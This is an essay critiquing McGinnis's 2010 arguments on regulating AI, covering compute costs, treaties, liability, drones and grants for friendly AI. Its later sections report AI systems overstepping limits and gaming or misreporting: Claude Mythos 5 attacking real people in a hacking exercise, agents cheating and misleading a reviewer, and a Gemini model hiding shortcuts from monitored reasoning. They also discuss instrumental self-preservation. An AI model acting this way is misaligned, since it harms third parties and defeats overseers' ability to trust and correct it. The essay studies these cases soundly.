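The best systems soon became too expensive for a college to train. A decade ago, the most expensive training run had cost less than a million dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the record is now in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI now reports that costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, but its earlier study of 45 leading models found 2.4-fold growth, and a tenfold rise since 2023 works out at only about twofold a year.

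A newcomer would have to spend even more than hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimates include only part of the price of the chips, in proportion to how much of their life a training run uses, but someone has to buy the chips first. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Developers also spend more on experiments than on the final training run. Final runs accounted for about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and Epoch AI found that they were also a minority of such spending at two much smaller Chinese companies. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* names just five laboratories, all American, as the frontier of AI computing at the end of that year.

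Even fewer companies make the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nvidia designs over 90 percent of the AI chips for data centers and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. McGinnis's comparison is therefore now nearly reversed on infrastructure, although port inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation and cannot detect a chip. The United States has used this concentration to restrict exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

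Garage developers can still follow some way behind the frontier, however, because the cost of repeating any given result falls quickly, as Roodman's figures show. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance drops five- to tenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* brings together three estimates that the computing needed to train such a model halves every six to eight months.

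If the computing needed to train a model halves every eight months, and chips keep delivering 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $75,000 in five years, which some individuals could afford. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), puts the halving time at two months, which would bring the cost down to the same level in about nineteen months. That figure depends on weights the researcher chose by judgment, so the slower estimates are safer to rely on. All these estimates describe progress while the leading developers keep working. Followers may learn a good deal from what the leaders publish and release, so a ban that stopped the leaders might slow everyone behind them too.

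Most people do not need to train a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone can download the finished system. Epoch AI calculates that the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. Running a model takes much less computing than training it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

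People can do some dangerous things with a downloaded model. In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build working attacks on Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that its developers had published but not yet shipped. Nuclear weapons offer no real parallel, because someone who obtains a bomb design still has to find the uranium, while a downloaded model is ready to use. In this respect AI is harder to control than McGinnis claimed, for a reason he did not give.

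The most capable AI, then, can't be built in a garage, though last year's can be used there. A ban on very large training runs could hold back new abilities for a few years but could not affect those already released. McGinnis would have called such a ban ineffective. Sastry and colleagues expect controls to delay the spread of an ability rather than prevent it, but they think the delay is worthwhile if society uses it to build defenses. Which of them is right depends on how much people can accomplish in the extra years, which can't be judged from how hard a ban is to enforce.

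### Checking a treaty on AI

Sotala and Yampolskiy replied to the garage claim in their survey, published at the end of 2014. They acknowledged that several writers, including McGinnis, thought AI much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. But they noted that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which governments might detect without elaborate surveillance. They offered this only as a plausible guess, but later evidence supports it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event," because it takes many chips, a lot of power and months of coordination. In 2023, only about 140 data centers were in the size class used to train GPT-4.

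Finding an AI data center is easier than learning what its computers are doing, because the same machines may serve a permitted experiment, a commercial product and an intelligence agency. Daley contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognize and have one purpose, with a fermenter that may hold beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An AI data center is somewhere in between. The more closely inspectors look, the more they learn about matters that the treaty does not cover, so governments limit what they may see. Opponents of the treaty then use the remaining doubts to demand closer inspection.

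Around the time of the essay, Carl Shulman proposed using AI systems as treaty inspectors, as Sotala and Yampolskiy recount. A human inspector with unlimited access would learn a rival's secrets, but an AI inspector with the same access could be made able to report only whether it had found a violation. AI could also sift the huge quantities of information that monitoring a treaty would produce. It might therefore make enforceable the same agreement that it makes necessary. McGinnis did not consider this possibility, though he expected AI to improve almost every other kind of public decision.

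Under the proposal, both governments would have to trust the inspecting machine, but if anyone could reliably build machines that deserve such trust, there would be much less need for a treaty. A simpler device that only confirms how a chip has been used might avoid this problem, since engineers could examine it fully. Daley doubts that either kind of technology can settle the matter, because a system that is better at spotting violations is also better at spying. How much doubt to tolerate is also a political choice. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number came from a seismologist's calculations. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

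Shulman and Armstrong agreed with much of what McGinnis said about the difficulty of a treaty, which they thought would require extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers. They added a problem he had missed: a country that secretly built a rapidly improving AI might become too strong for other states to punish, unlike one that secretly built a bomb. Still, they thought governments had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, because deterrence lets the world live with one more nuclear power, while a single uncontrolled AI project could endanger every state, including the one that started it. McGinnis considered the drawbacks of a treaty without asking whether this larger danger might make governments willing to accept them.

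People still disagree about whether a ban would work. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* presents a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for an international body that would ban large-scale training, with penalties as severe as destroying a violator's infrastructure. It concedes that telling benign work from dangerous work would be hard. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect that the United States would obey any such treaty and China would cheat.

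### The oath and the domestic ban

McGinnis gave four reasons Joy's oath would fail. Many scientists would refuse to swear it because they did not share Joy's fears, and many governments would not let their scientists keep it. Other scientists would break it for industry money. Those who sincerely tried to keep it would not know how, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI.

Events have mostly supported him. Google's employees protested on moral grounds against their company's work on Project Maven, an early Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage with AI. Google gave up the contract, but the work continued without it, and Palantir now supplies the Maven platform that the Pentagon used in Iran.

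His last objection applies to laws as much as to oaths. The graphics cards in Krizhevsky's bedroom existed because people wanted better-looking video games. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came out of research on translation in 2017, and its inventors used about as much data and computing as others had before them. Nobody drafting a prohibition in 2010 would have thought to include graphics cards or translation research. To be sure of stopping strong AI, a lawmaker would have had to forbid a large part of computer science.

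He wrote that the oath's weakness showed Joy's objective to be "impossible to achieve," but it showed only that a promise without inspectors or penalties would not achieve it. He was more cautious about a legal ban within one country, which he called difficult. Many laws are difficult to enforce against people who profit from breaking them, yet some still reduce the activity substantially. With five laboratories at the frontier, a government that wanted to stop the largest projects on its territory would at least know where they were.

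### From bans to rules

Nearly everything in Part III concerns prohibition, but McGinnis extended the conclusion to heavy regulation. Such regulation could range from a licensing system to extensive safety standards, and his reasons apply to some forms much more than others.

Most of his objections do not apply to a duty to test AI systems before selling them. Such a duty needs no treaty, since a country can test foreign products at the point of sale, as it does with cars. It does not forbid research, and it can exempt the armed forces. The testers examine a finished system, so no one has to predict which discoveries will matter. The rule would miss someone working in a garage who sells nothing, but it could still be useful. Military competition becomes relevant only if testing is so slow or costly that it holds back the companies the armed forces rely on.

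The article's argument that bans and strict rules would be futile applies even less to liability, which makes developers pay for the harm their systems do. Courts act after the damage and need no inspectors. Hobbyists working in garages are still a problem, because they may have no money to pay. Liability also has a more serious weakness, unrelated to futility. As Sastry and colleagues observe, some harms are so large that nobody could compensate for them, and a company that would be bankrupt anyway has little reason to fear a bigger judgment.

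His argument is strong against licences, meaning rules that forbid anyone to train a powerful model without permission. The government has to find unlicensed projects, and refusing or long delaying a licence reduces the country's lead. In 2010 such a system would have meant licensing colleges and people working in garages, and he would have been right to call it hopeless. Today the applicants would be a handful of very large companies, so enforcement is now the smaller problem, and his case rests mostly on the loss of military advantage.

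McGinnis's better argument against mandatory testing appears in his discussion of how to fund friendly AI. There he wrote that government lacks the knowledge to set clear requirements for friendly AI, and in a footnote he recommended peer review over regulation for technical questions that officials cannot reduce to rules. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection to regulation. But the experts who would do the peer review could also advise a regulator. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal for review boards, modeled on those that oversee medical research, which could respond to a risky project with anything from supervision to a ban. They also mention that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had called for a federal board to review dangerous research, in a book published six years before McGinnis's essay. McGinnis did not discuss such boards, though they would need much the same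 people as his grant panels.

A defender of McGinnis could cite Sastry and colleagues, who favor regulation but argue that rules on the sale and use of AI would not be enough to prevent the worst harms. Thieves can steal a model before it goes on sale, people can run copies where no regulator will find them, and a dangerous system might do its damage inside the company that built it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must also regulate development. McGinnis's argument doesn't count against rules on sale and use, but those rules offer the least protection against strong AI. Rules on development might offer more, but they would slow the leading developers, which raises his objection about military advantage. To reject them, he needed to weigh the lead a country would lose against the danger it would avoid. He never did, largely because he thought the danger was small.

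## Why the article thought the dangers were overstated

McGinnis thought that both common fears about AI rested on mistaken assumptions. In his view, people who feared losing control of the machines assumed that strong AI "will necessarily reflect human malevolence," and people who feared robotic weapons assumed that such weapons would necessarily make human malevolence worse. He argued against both assumptions in Part IV of the essay, but the word "necessarily" makes them easy to refute, and Joy, for one, had warned only of a risk.

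The same problem affects his claim that the threat to human existence "can be dissolved if there is a substantial possibility of constructing friendly AI." Being able to build a safe reactor doesn't protect anyone from a badly built one. McGinnis acknowledged in a footnote that AI is "potentially friendly but not necessarily so." To show that the danger was small, he had to show that unfriendly AI was unlikely to arise or easy to prevent, and he argued for both.

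### Natural selection and the will to power

Humans, like other animals, often put their own welfare and that of their relatives first. McGinnis attributed this to natural selection, because animals that looked after themselves left more descendants. AI will not be the direct product of biological evolution and need not come from any similar process, so he saw no reason to assume that it would evade constraints or try to take power. He thought people who assumed this were anthropomorphizing AI, a habit he blamed partly on science fiction.

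He allowed two exceptions. Researchers might breed AI through "a kind of tournament of creation," in which versions advance by defeating other versions, and the winners might be more dangerous. Malevolence, or at least a will to power, might also emerge unplanned from some line of research. He did not estimate how likely either was.

His warning against anthropomorphism is widely shared, even by people far more worried about AI. The Oxford philosopher Bostrom made the same point at the start of *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), using an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if an alien would be attracted to the same things as a man. Bostrom added that an AI could be even less human than an alien, because the alien would at least have evolved.

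McGinnis's account of where AI comes from has held up less well. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model tries many responses to a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Like natural selection, this strengthens whatever works, whether or not anyone intended it, though it involves no tournament between rival machines and doesn't favor survival for its own sake. A model that scores higher by slipping past a restriction learns to do so again. Language models also begin by learning to predict human writing, which contains plenty of lying, scheming and clinging to power, so they have a connection to human nature that the machines McGinnis had in mind lacked.

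### Omohundro's chess robot

One can reply to McGinnis while accepting everything he wrote about evolution. At an AI conference in Memphis in March 2008, a speaker on the ethics of military robots suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who spoke later, answered that even a chess robot could be dangerous (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

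If the robot chooses whichever actions it expects will win the most games, it will stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. More computing power and energy would help it win, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from others. It will also resist changes to its goal, because a robot with a different goal might give up chess. None of this involves malice, fear of death or any other trait that animals evolved.

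Omohundro expected advanced systems to become this single-minded because inconsistent ones waste their resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. An AI that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. But this shows only that its preferences would be consistent, and a machine could consistently prefer to finish its work and then be switched off. The conclusion about survival also assumes that the machine's goal extends into the future.

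Bostrom made that assumption explicit. An agent with a long-term goal can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists later, so it has some reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its own survival. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because filing avoids trouble that would interfere with most of their other plans. Other considerations can outweigh this kind of reason, and it hardly applies to a system that answers one question and stops. It applies much more to the agents developers now build to work unsupervised for hours or days.

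McGinnis could have answered this argument. Omohundro (2007) had posted it online in *The Basic AI Drives* more than two years before McGinnis's essay appeared, and it was published in a conference volume in February 2008. None of McGinnis's footnotes cites it. His view persisted despite the argument. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, still listed among the common objections the claim that drives for self-preservation and control have to be programmed in and don't arise on their own.

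McGinnis's view is consistent with Omohundro's definition of drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted," because McGinnis expected programmers to counteract them. The two men disagree mostly about how hard that would be.

### Whether indifference is easy to cure

McGinnis saw that an AI without malice might still solve a problem in a way that hurt people, unless someone programmed it otherwise. He considered this indifference a greater problem than malevolence but "much more easily cured," because programmers could make AI weigh human values in its decisions. To call the threats "probably manageable," however, he needed the cure to be fairly easy, not just easier than curing malevolence. His only support was a citation of Yudkowsky's 2001 design document. By 2009 Yudkowsky was arguing, in the essay "Value is Fragile," that leaving out a single part of human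 values could ruin the result.

Sotala and Yampolskiy explained that the programming might go wrong because philosophers have never produced a satisfactory formal statement of what people value, and every simple version has a loophole. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they preferred whatever was easiest to provide. Bostrom observed that it would be easier to build an AI that counts the grains of sand on a Philippine island than one with human-like values. McGinnis wanted a more modest AI, one that would not harm people or limit their freedom. But surgeons injure people to heal them, and quarantines limit freedom to prevent harm, so a programmer would still have to say which harms and limits count.

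Both sides imagined that somebody would write the values down. Developers now train models on examples instead. Google DeepMind researchers traced most of the safety-relevant behavior of Gemini models, in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, to the initial training on text and to supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which the model learns from examples of the answers its developers want. Reinforcement learning seemed to matter less, though the researchers did not extend the finding to other companies' models.

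Learning from examples has made the specification problem much less severe than Sotala and Yampolskiy feared. A current model can usually distinguish surgery from a stabbing, although nobody has given it a definition of harm. McGinnis deserves some credit for being more hopeful than his critics that machines could take human values into account. However, a model that can recognize harm does not always avoid causing it, and the evidence from 2026 mostly concerns this gap between recognition and behavior.

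### What developers can fix

Some known faults have become cheap to reduce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten of them in small open models, including deception, power seeking and exploiting loopholes in a task. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and built on one another's results. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips.

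Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

The faults became smaller but did not disappear. In two runs on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans.

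The agents could make progress because all ten faults already had tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and that they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about research that people cannot easily judge. If AI does such research, its results may look convincing but contain errors that neither humans nor machines notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system.

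### What trained models have done

In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that limit hacking in Anthropic's general releases were off. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

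In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

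The episode fits Omohundro's account better than the idea that machines have a will to power, because the model treated a stranger's software project as a means of completing its task. It supports Omohundro only partially, because he also predicted that machines would resist being switched off and would gather resources for later. A defender of McGinnis could add that a model that believes its victims are simulated has not decided to harm anyone. That defense is weak where the model could say, when asked, that the victims were real. Its developers had taught it what harm is, but it did not reliably act on that knowledge.

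Training against bad behavior can also teach a model to hide it. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon itself were more encouraging. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

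McGinnis gave one sentence to the problem of assurance, writing that the key would be "to assure such programming." This has turned out to be the larger part of the task. Developers have become fairly good at giving models human values, but they still have no dependable way to confirm that a model will act on them.

### Robots in place of soldiers

McGinnis argued that wars will happen with or without AI, so the right question is what changes when robots replace human soldiers. He expected three benefits. Chemical and biological weapons would be less useful against an army of machines. Commanders who risked only machines could use stun guns and other non-lethal weapons. And robotic weapons would favor the developed world, particularly the United States, which he trusted to keep the peace.

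In 2010 the Predator drone was almost the only evidence available. The war in Ukraine has since provided a far larger test, although people still fly most of the drones there remotely. Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, told the New York Times in 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of the casualties on both sides.

Drones have not made chemical weapons less useful in Ukraine. Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in July 2025 that Russian forces were dropping a choking agent from drones to drive soldiers out of their trenches and shoot them. McGinnis's point may hold for an army that has replaced its infantry with machines, but no army has done so, and drones give an attacker another way to gas soldiers on the ground.

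McGinnis's expectation about non-lethal force has held up less well. Drone pilots usually sit well behind the front, yet they fly explosives into individual soldiers. He was right that armies kill partly to protect their own troops, but they also kill because a dead enemy cannot fight the next day, and robots do not change that. In his favor, Ukraine has published instructions for surrendering to a drone, and in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported taking prisoners with drones and ground robots alone. Infantry might have fired sooner, since soldiers approaching an enemy position cannot safely wait to see whether the enemy surrenders.

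Developed countries' advantage has shrunk as drones have become cheaper. Small attack drones cost a few hundred dollars, and armed groups around the world now use them. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Iran, one of the rogue states McGinnis named, designed the long-range drones that Russia has sent against Ukrainian cities by the thousands. Cheap drones have also helped Ukraine resist a much larger army, and supporters of the weaker side in a war may welcome that change, but McGinnis's argument relied on the technology strengthening the leading power.

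He also argued that Predators could kill terrorists without the large wars that would cause more collateral damage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that American drones killed between 2,515 and 4,026 people in Pakistan, including 424 to 969 civilians. An invasion would almost certainly have killed more, but the United States was unlikely to invade Pakistan, and for many of those strikes the realistic alternative was doing nothing. Whether drones reduced the killing depends on how often they replaced a larger attack and how often they made possible an attack that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

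### The law of war

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. It also forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. McGinnis thought both rules could apply to robots and might even become stricter. Robots might in time distinguish soldiers from civilians better than other weapons do. Protecting a robot is also less necessary than protecting a soldier, so it could justify less force and less harm to bystanders.

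The argument about proportionality holds for any single attack. But robots also make attacks cheaper and safer for the attacker, so there may be many more of them. Total civilian deaths could then rise even if each attack satisfied the rule.

Better sensors help civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had used drones to hunt civilians along the Dnipro river in Kherson province, and it classed the killings as crimes against humanity. The operators could see whom they were attacking through the drones' cameras. Even an attacker who wants to avoid civilians can misread what the camera shows. In August 2021 American forces followed a car around Kabul by drone for hours, decided that the driver was a terrorist, and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. As with the school in Minab, the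 weapon hit the target it was aimed at, but the attackers had chosen the wrong target.

People chose the targets in Kherson and Kabul, but if software chooses targets, it may be hard to prove that anyone intended to hit civilians. McGinnis wrote that the ban on deliberately harming civilians "should have no less force" when robots do the damage, but he did not discuss whom a court should punish. The commander who sent the robot is the obvious candidate, though a commander with good reason to trust the machine may have committed no crime.

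On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that the conference did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. McGinnis considered weapons bans infeasible and would not have been surprised by this. The decision is compatible with his view that the law of war "can be adapted to the use of robots," since new rules would be one way to adapt it. But it suggests that many governments no longer expect existing law to be enough.

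### Arming AI while making it friendly

McGinnis anticipated the objection that a country cannot sensibly both arm AI and make it friendly. He replied that robotic weapons do not require strong AI, so a country could build them without creating machines that might displace humanity. If military competition did lead countries to put strong AI in weapons, he argued, the United States would have powerful incentives to keep it from behaving as Joy feared. He also thought that advanced industrial nations would probably be more careful about these dangers than other countries, "particularly if they have an ongoing friendly AI program."

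In 2010, weapons and strong AI were easy to separate because the software that flew a Predator had little to do with research on general intelligence. Most small drones still don't depend on such research. But in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Military money and civilian research now both support these companies' general-purpose models, which are the closest thing to strong AI.

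Military use also complicates training. Developers can teach a model to refuse all requests for help in hurting people, and they can test whether it does. An army needs a model that will help hurt some people, on some orders, and refuse otherwise. That is much harder to teach and test, and a mistake in either direction could get people killed.

McGinnis was right that governments have an incentive to control their weapons, since no government wants weapons that attack its own people. But that incentive does not make them able to do so, and the companies and government institute involved in the incidents of 2026 also had strong reasons to want their models to behave. The ability to control these machines would have to come from research, so McGinnis's last reply depended on a friendly AI program that did not exist in 2010 and that he was asking the government to create.

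## The proposal to fund friendly AI with public grants

In a single paragraph, McGinnis proposed that the government fund friendly AI as it funds medical research through the National Institutes of Health. Researchers would propose projects, and panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose those designed both to advance AI and to include appropriate safeguards. The program would start out "quite modest and inexpensive," and the government could expand it once it had demonstrably advanced the goals of friendly AI.

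The NIH leaves most scientific judgments to scientists. A panel drawn mainly from outside the government scores each application, an advisory council reviews the scores, and the director of the institute concerned decides what to fund. Officials need to know which experts to ask, but don't have to answer the scientific questions themselves. This arrangement suited McGinnis, who thought the government knew too little about friendly AI to do anything more ambitious. He did not propose a budget or name an agency, and the panels would have had to decide what counts as an appropriate safeguard.

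McGinnis's rule that every funded project must advance AI is odd for a safety program. Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed with Yudkowsky that research might show that whole classes of AI design are unsafe, and that it would be better to learn this before anyone had invested heavily in them. Such a finding could be worth more than a working system, but it would not advance AI, so a panel that applied the rule strictly would have rejected the project.

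### Grants, prizes and mandates

A prize pays whoever first reaches a stated goal. McGinnis cited a paper by William Masters and Benoit Delbecq, who thought prizes useful when the goal is difficult but feasible, success is clearly measurable, and an impartial body pays out predictably. Friendly AI didn't meet the second condition because nobody could define the finished product clearly enough to reward it, and McGinnis thought the same might be true of steps along the way. He did suggest prizes for other beneficial technologies, and the 2007 driverless-car race that he cited as evidence of progress in AI carried a first prize of $2 million. Judges can see whether a car finishes a course, but they can't conclude that an AI is friendly just because it has never harmed anyone, since it may not yet have had the opportunity.

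A prize for friendly AI would have had another drawback, which he did not mention. Because it would go to the first team to finish, it would reward speed, and careful teams would have to cover their own costs until they won.

Some intermediate goals can be measured today. Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, all of which came with tests, and a government could offer a prize for the largest improvement on each. But some of those agents cheated, and people competing for a large prize would be tempted to do the same, so McGinnis's caution about prizes has held up well.

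The difficulty of measuring progress is also a problem for his own plan. If nobody can measure progress toward friendly AI well enough to award a prize, it is hard to see how anyone could measure it well enough to justify expanding the program. He could answer that experts often recognize good work that they could not have specified beforehand, which is how journals choose papers. That is probably enough for renewing a small grant but a weak basis for spending billions. Sotala and Yampolskiy recount that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed funding safe AI the way venture capitalists fund companies. The funder would back promising teams and cut off any that failed to make significant progress, so it would need a measure of progress even sooner.

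McGinnis rejected mandates on how developers must build AI because officials did not know what to require. Grants have an advantage here because a mistaken one usually wastes only the money spent on one project, while a mistaken mandate binds every developer, including those who know better.

Yudkowsky and McGinnis both preferred supporting friendly AI to regulating AI, but they differed over how far to trust the field to make AI friendly on its own. Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the problem of friendliness. McGinnis could not rule out that a less friendly AI would come first, and he wanted public money to give friendly AI "the momentum to triumph."

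In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) had already quoted Yudkowsky's passage and objected that the Singularity Institute made a fundamental error by overlooking the importance of politics. Hibbard wanted the government to regulate AI. McGinnis agreed with him that government should have a role, but agreed with Yudkowsky that it should not write the rules.

### What the money was supposed to buy

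McGinnis supported public grants mainly because he thought they would make careful projects more likely to succeed before careless ones. Grants would encourage developers to take safety seriously. If the resulting AI could "maintain a head start in calculating power," people could use it to find ways to prevent the dangers of other AI. He admitted that this was not guaranteed to work.

Without the head start, the argument is incomplete. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that a proposal that makes some AIs safe must also make nearly all the others safe or keep them from doing much harm. McGinnis relied on friendly AI to do this but did not explain how it would. Yudkowsky had faced the same problem in 2001. He compared a series of independent superintelligent machines to cards turned over from a deck. Sooner or later one would be the ace of spades, an aggressive machine that attacks everyone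 who lacks an impregnable defense. He therefore thought it likely that a friendly AI would become a kind of operating system for the whole solar system, stepping in only to stop people from harming others.

McGinnis seems to have meant something milder, such as AI that helps people design defenses. Most people would find that easier to accept, but the defenses would have to work against every dangerous AI that anyone built later.

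His other reason was that AI would help society manage the rest of its technology. Biotechnology and nanotechnology were creating risks and benefits faster than governments could assess them, and AI, unlike either field, can supply the analysis that governments need. He gave the example of global warming, a risk that few people recognized when they began using energy-intensive machines. AI might act as a "fire alarm" for such dangers, and it might also show that a popular fear was groundless. It could also improve forecasts of earthquakes, storms and asteroid strikes, which would help governments decide which to prepare for first. He compared society to the American military, whose drones were already collecting more information than it could analyze.

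Everyone gains from a sensible law or an early warning, including people who never paid for the AI behind it. Economists call this a positive spillover. The developer can't charge for the full benefit and so invests less than would be best for society. A subsidy can make up the difference.

The argument for public grants is now much weaker for AI in general, because the leading companies already invest heavily in it. It is stronger for uses that nobody expects to profit from, and for the data those uses depend on. Since 2023, neural networks built by Google and Huawei have matched or beaten the best conventional weather forecasts on many measures, after training on decades of weather records compiled by a publicly funded European center.

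Safety research is an even better candidate for public grants. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and substantial spillovers, which is the usual reason for public research grants. It is less clear how much of the remaining safety work is exploratory and how much consists of small improvements that companies would pay for anyway. McGinnis used the spillover argument to justify funding AI as a whole, but it better supports the part of his program concerned with safeguards.

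### Differential progress and a toy race

Nick Bostrom had already named McGinnis's general strategy "differential technological progress". It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. McGinnis took up only the second half. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that a government could pursue the strategy through funding, review boards or both. They thought it difficult to decide which technologies to slow down and which to speed up. Better communication networks, for example, might give a dangerous AI more machines to break into, or might become harder to attack. Some researchers thought it dangerous to develop general AI before anyone had solved the safety problems, while others wanted to develop it early, when primitive tools would keep progress slow.

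Every project funded by McGinnis's proposed grants would have had to make AI both more capable and safer. Whether the grants would have helped depends on how much of the new capability would have reached careless developers. A simplified model of a race, with invented numbers, illustrates this.

Suppose that careful projects together complete strong AI at a rate *f* and careless ones at a rate *u*, where a rate of 1 means an average of one success per decade. Suppose also that the chance of success in any month doesn't depend on how long the work has gone on, and that whoever finishes first wins. The careful projects then win with probability *f*/(*f* + *u*), and the average wait for strong AI is 10/(*f* + *u*) years. Economists have modeled patent races similarly since the 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on their work.

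Now add a subsidy that raises the careful rate by *s*. Some of what the funded projects learn makes AI in general more powerful, so the careless rate also rises, by *ks*, where *k* measures the capability spillover. The careful projects' chance of winning becomes

(*f* + *s*) / (*f* + *s* + *u* + *ks*)

which is an improvement only if *k* is less than *u*/*f*.

Suppose *f* is 1, *u* is 3 and *s* is 1. Careful projects then begin with a 25 percent chance, which rises to 36 percent (2/5.5) if *k* is 0.5 and falls to 22 percent (2/9) if *k* is 4. The subsidy leaves the odds unchanged if *k* is 3.

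The careless projects can gain almost three times as much as the careful ones before the subsidy does harm. That threshold is so high because the careful projects start from so little. Doubling their rate from 1 to 2 improves the odds even if the careless rate rises from 3 to 5. The threshold falls as the two sides become more evenly matched, and once they are level, *k* must be below 1. Spillover also limits how much a larger subsidy can help. With *k* at 0.5, the careful projects' chance approaches 67 percent as the subsidy grows but never reaches it.

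The subsidy also makes AI arrive sooner, whatever the spillover. The average wait falls from 2.5 years to 1.8 if *k* is 0.5, and to 1.1 if *k* is 4. The toy race counts every careful win as safe, but a careful project with less time may make mistakes. Suppose that, without the subsidy, careful winners would make their AI safe 80 percent of the time. The overall chance of a safe result would then be 20 percent (80 percent of 25 percent). With the subsidy and *k* at 0.5, that chance improves only if careful winners still succeed more than 55 percent of the time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason why having less time could make them less likely to succeed. Researchers use each generation of AI to help with safety research, and if generations arrive twice as fast, they have half as long to use each one.

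Rules fit into the same race, and their effect depends on whom they slow down.

| Policy in the toy race | *f* | *u* | Chance that careful projects win | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1 | 3 | 25% | 2.5 years |
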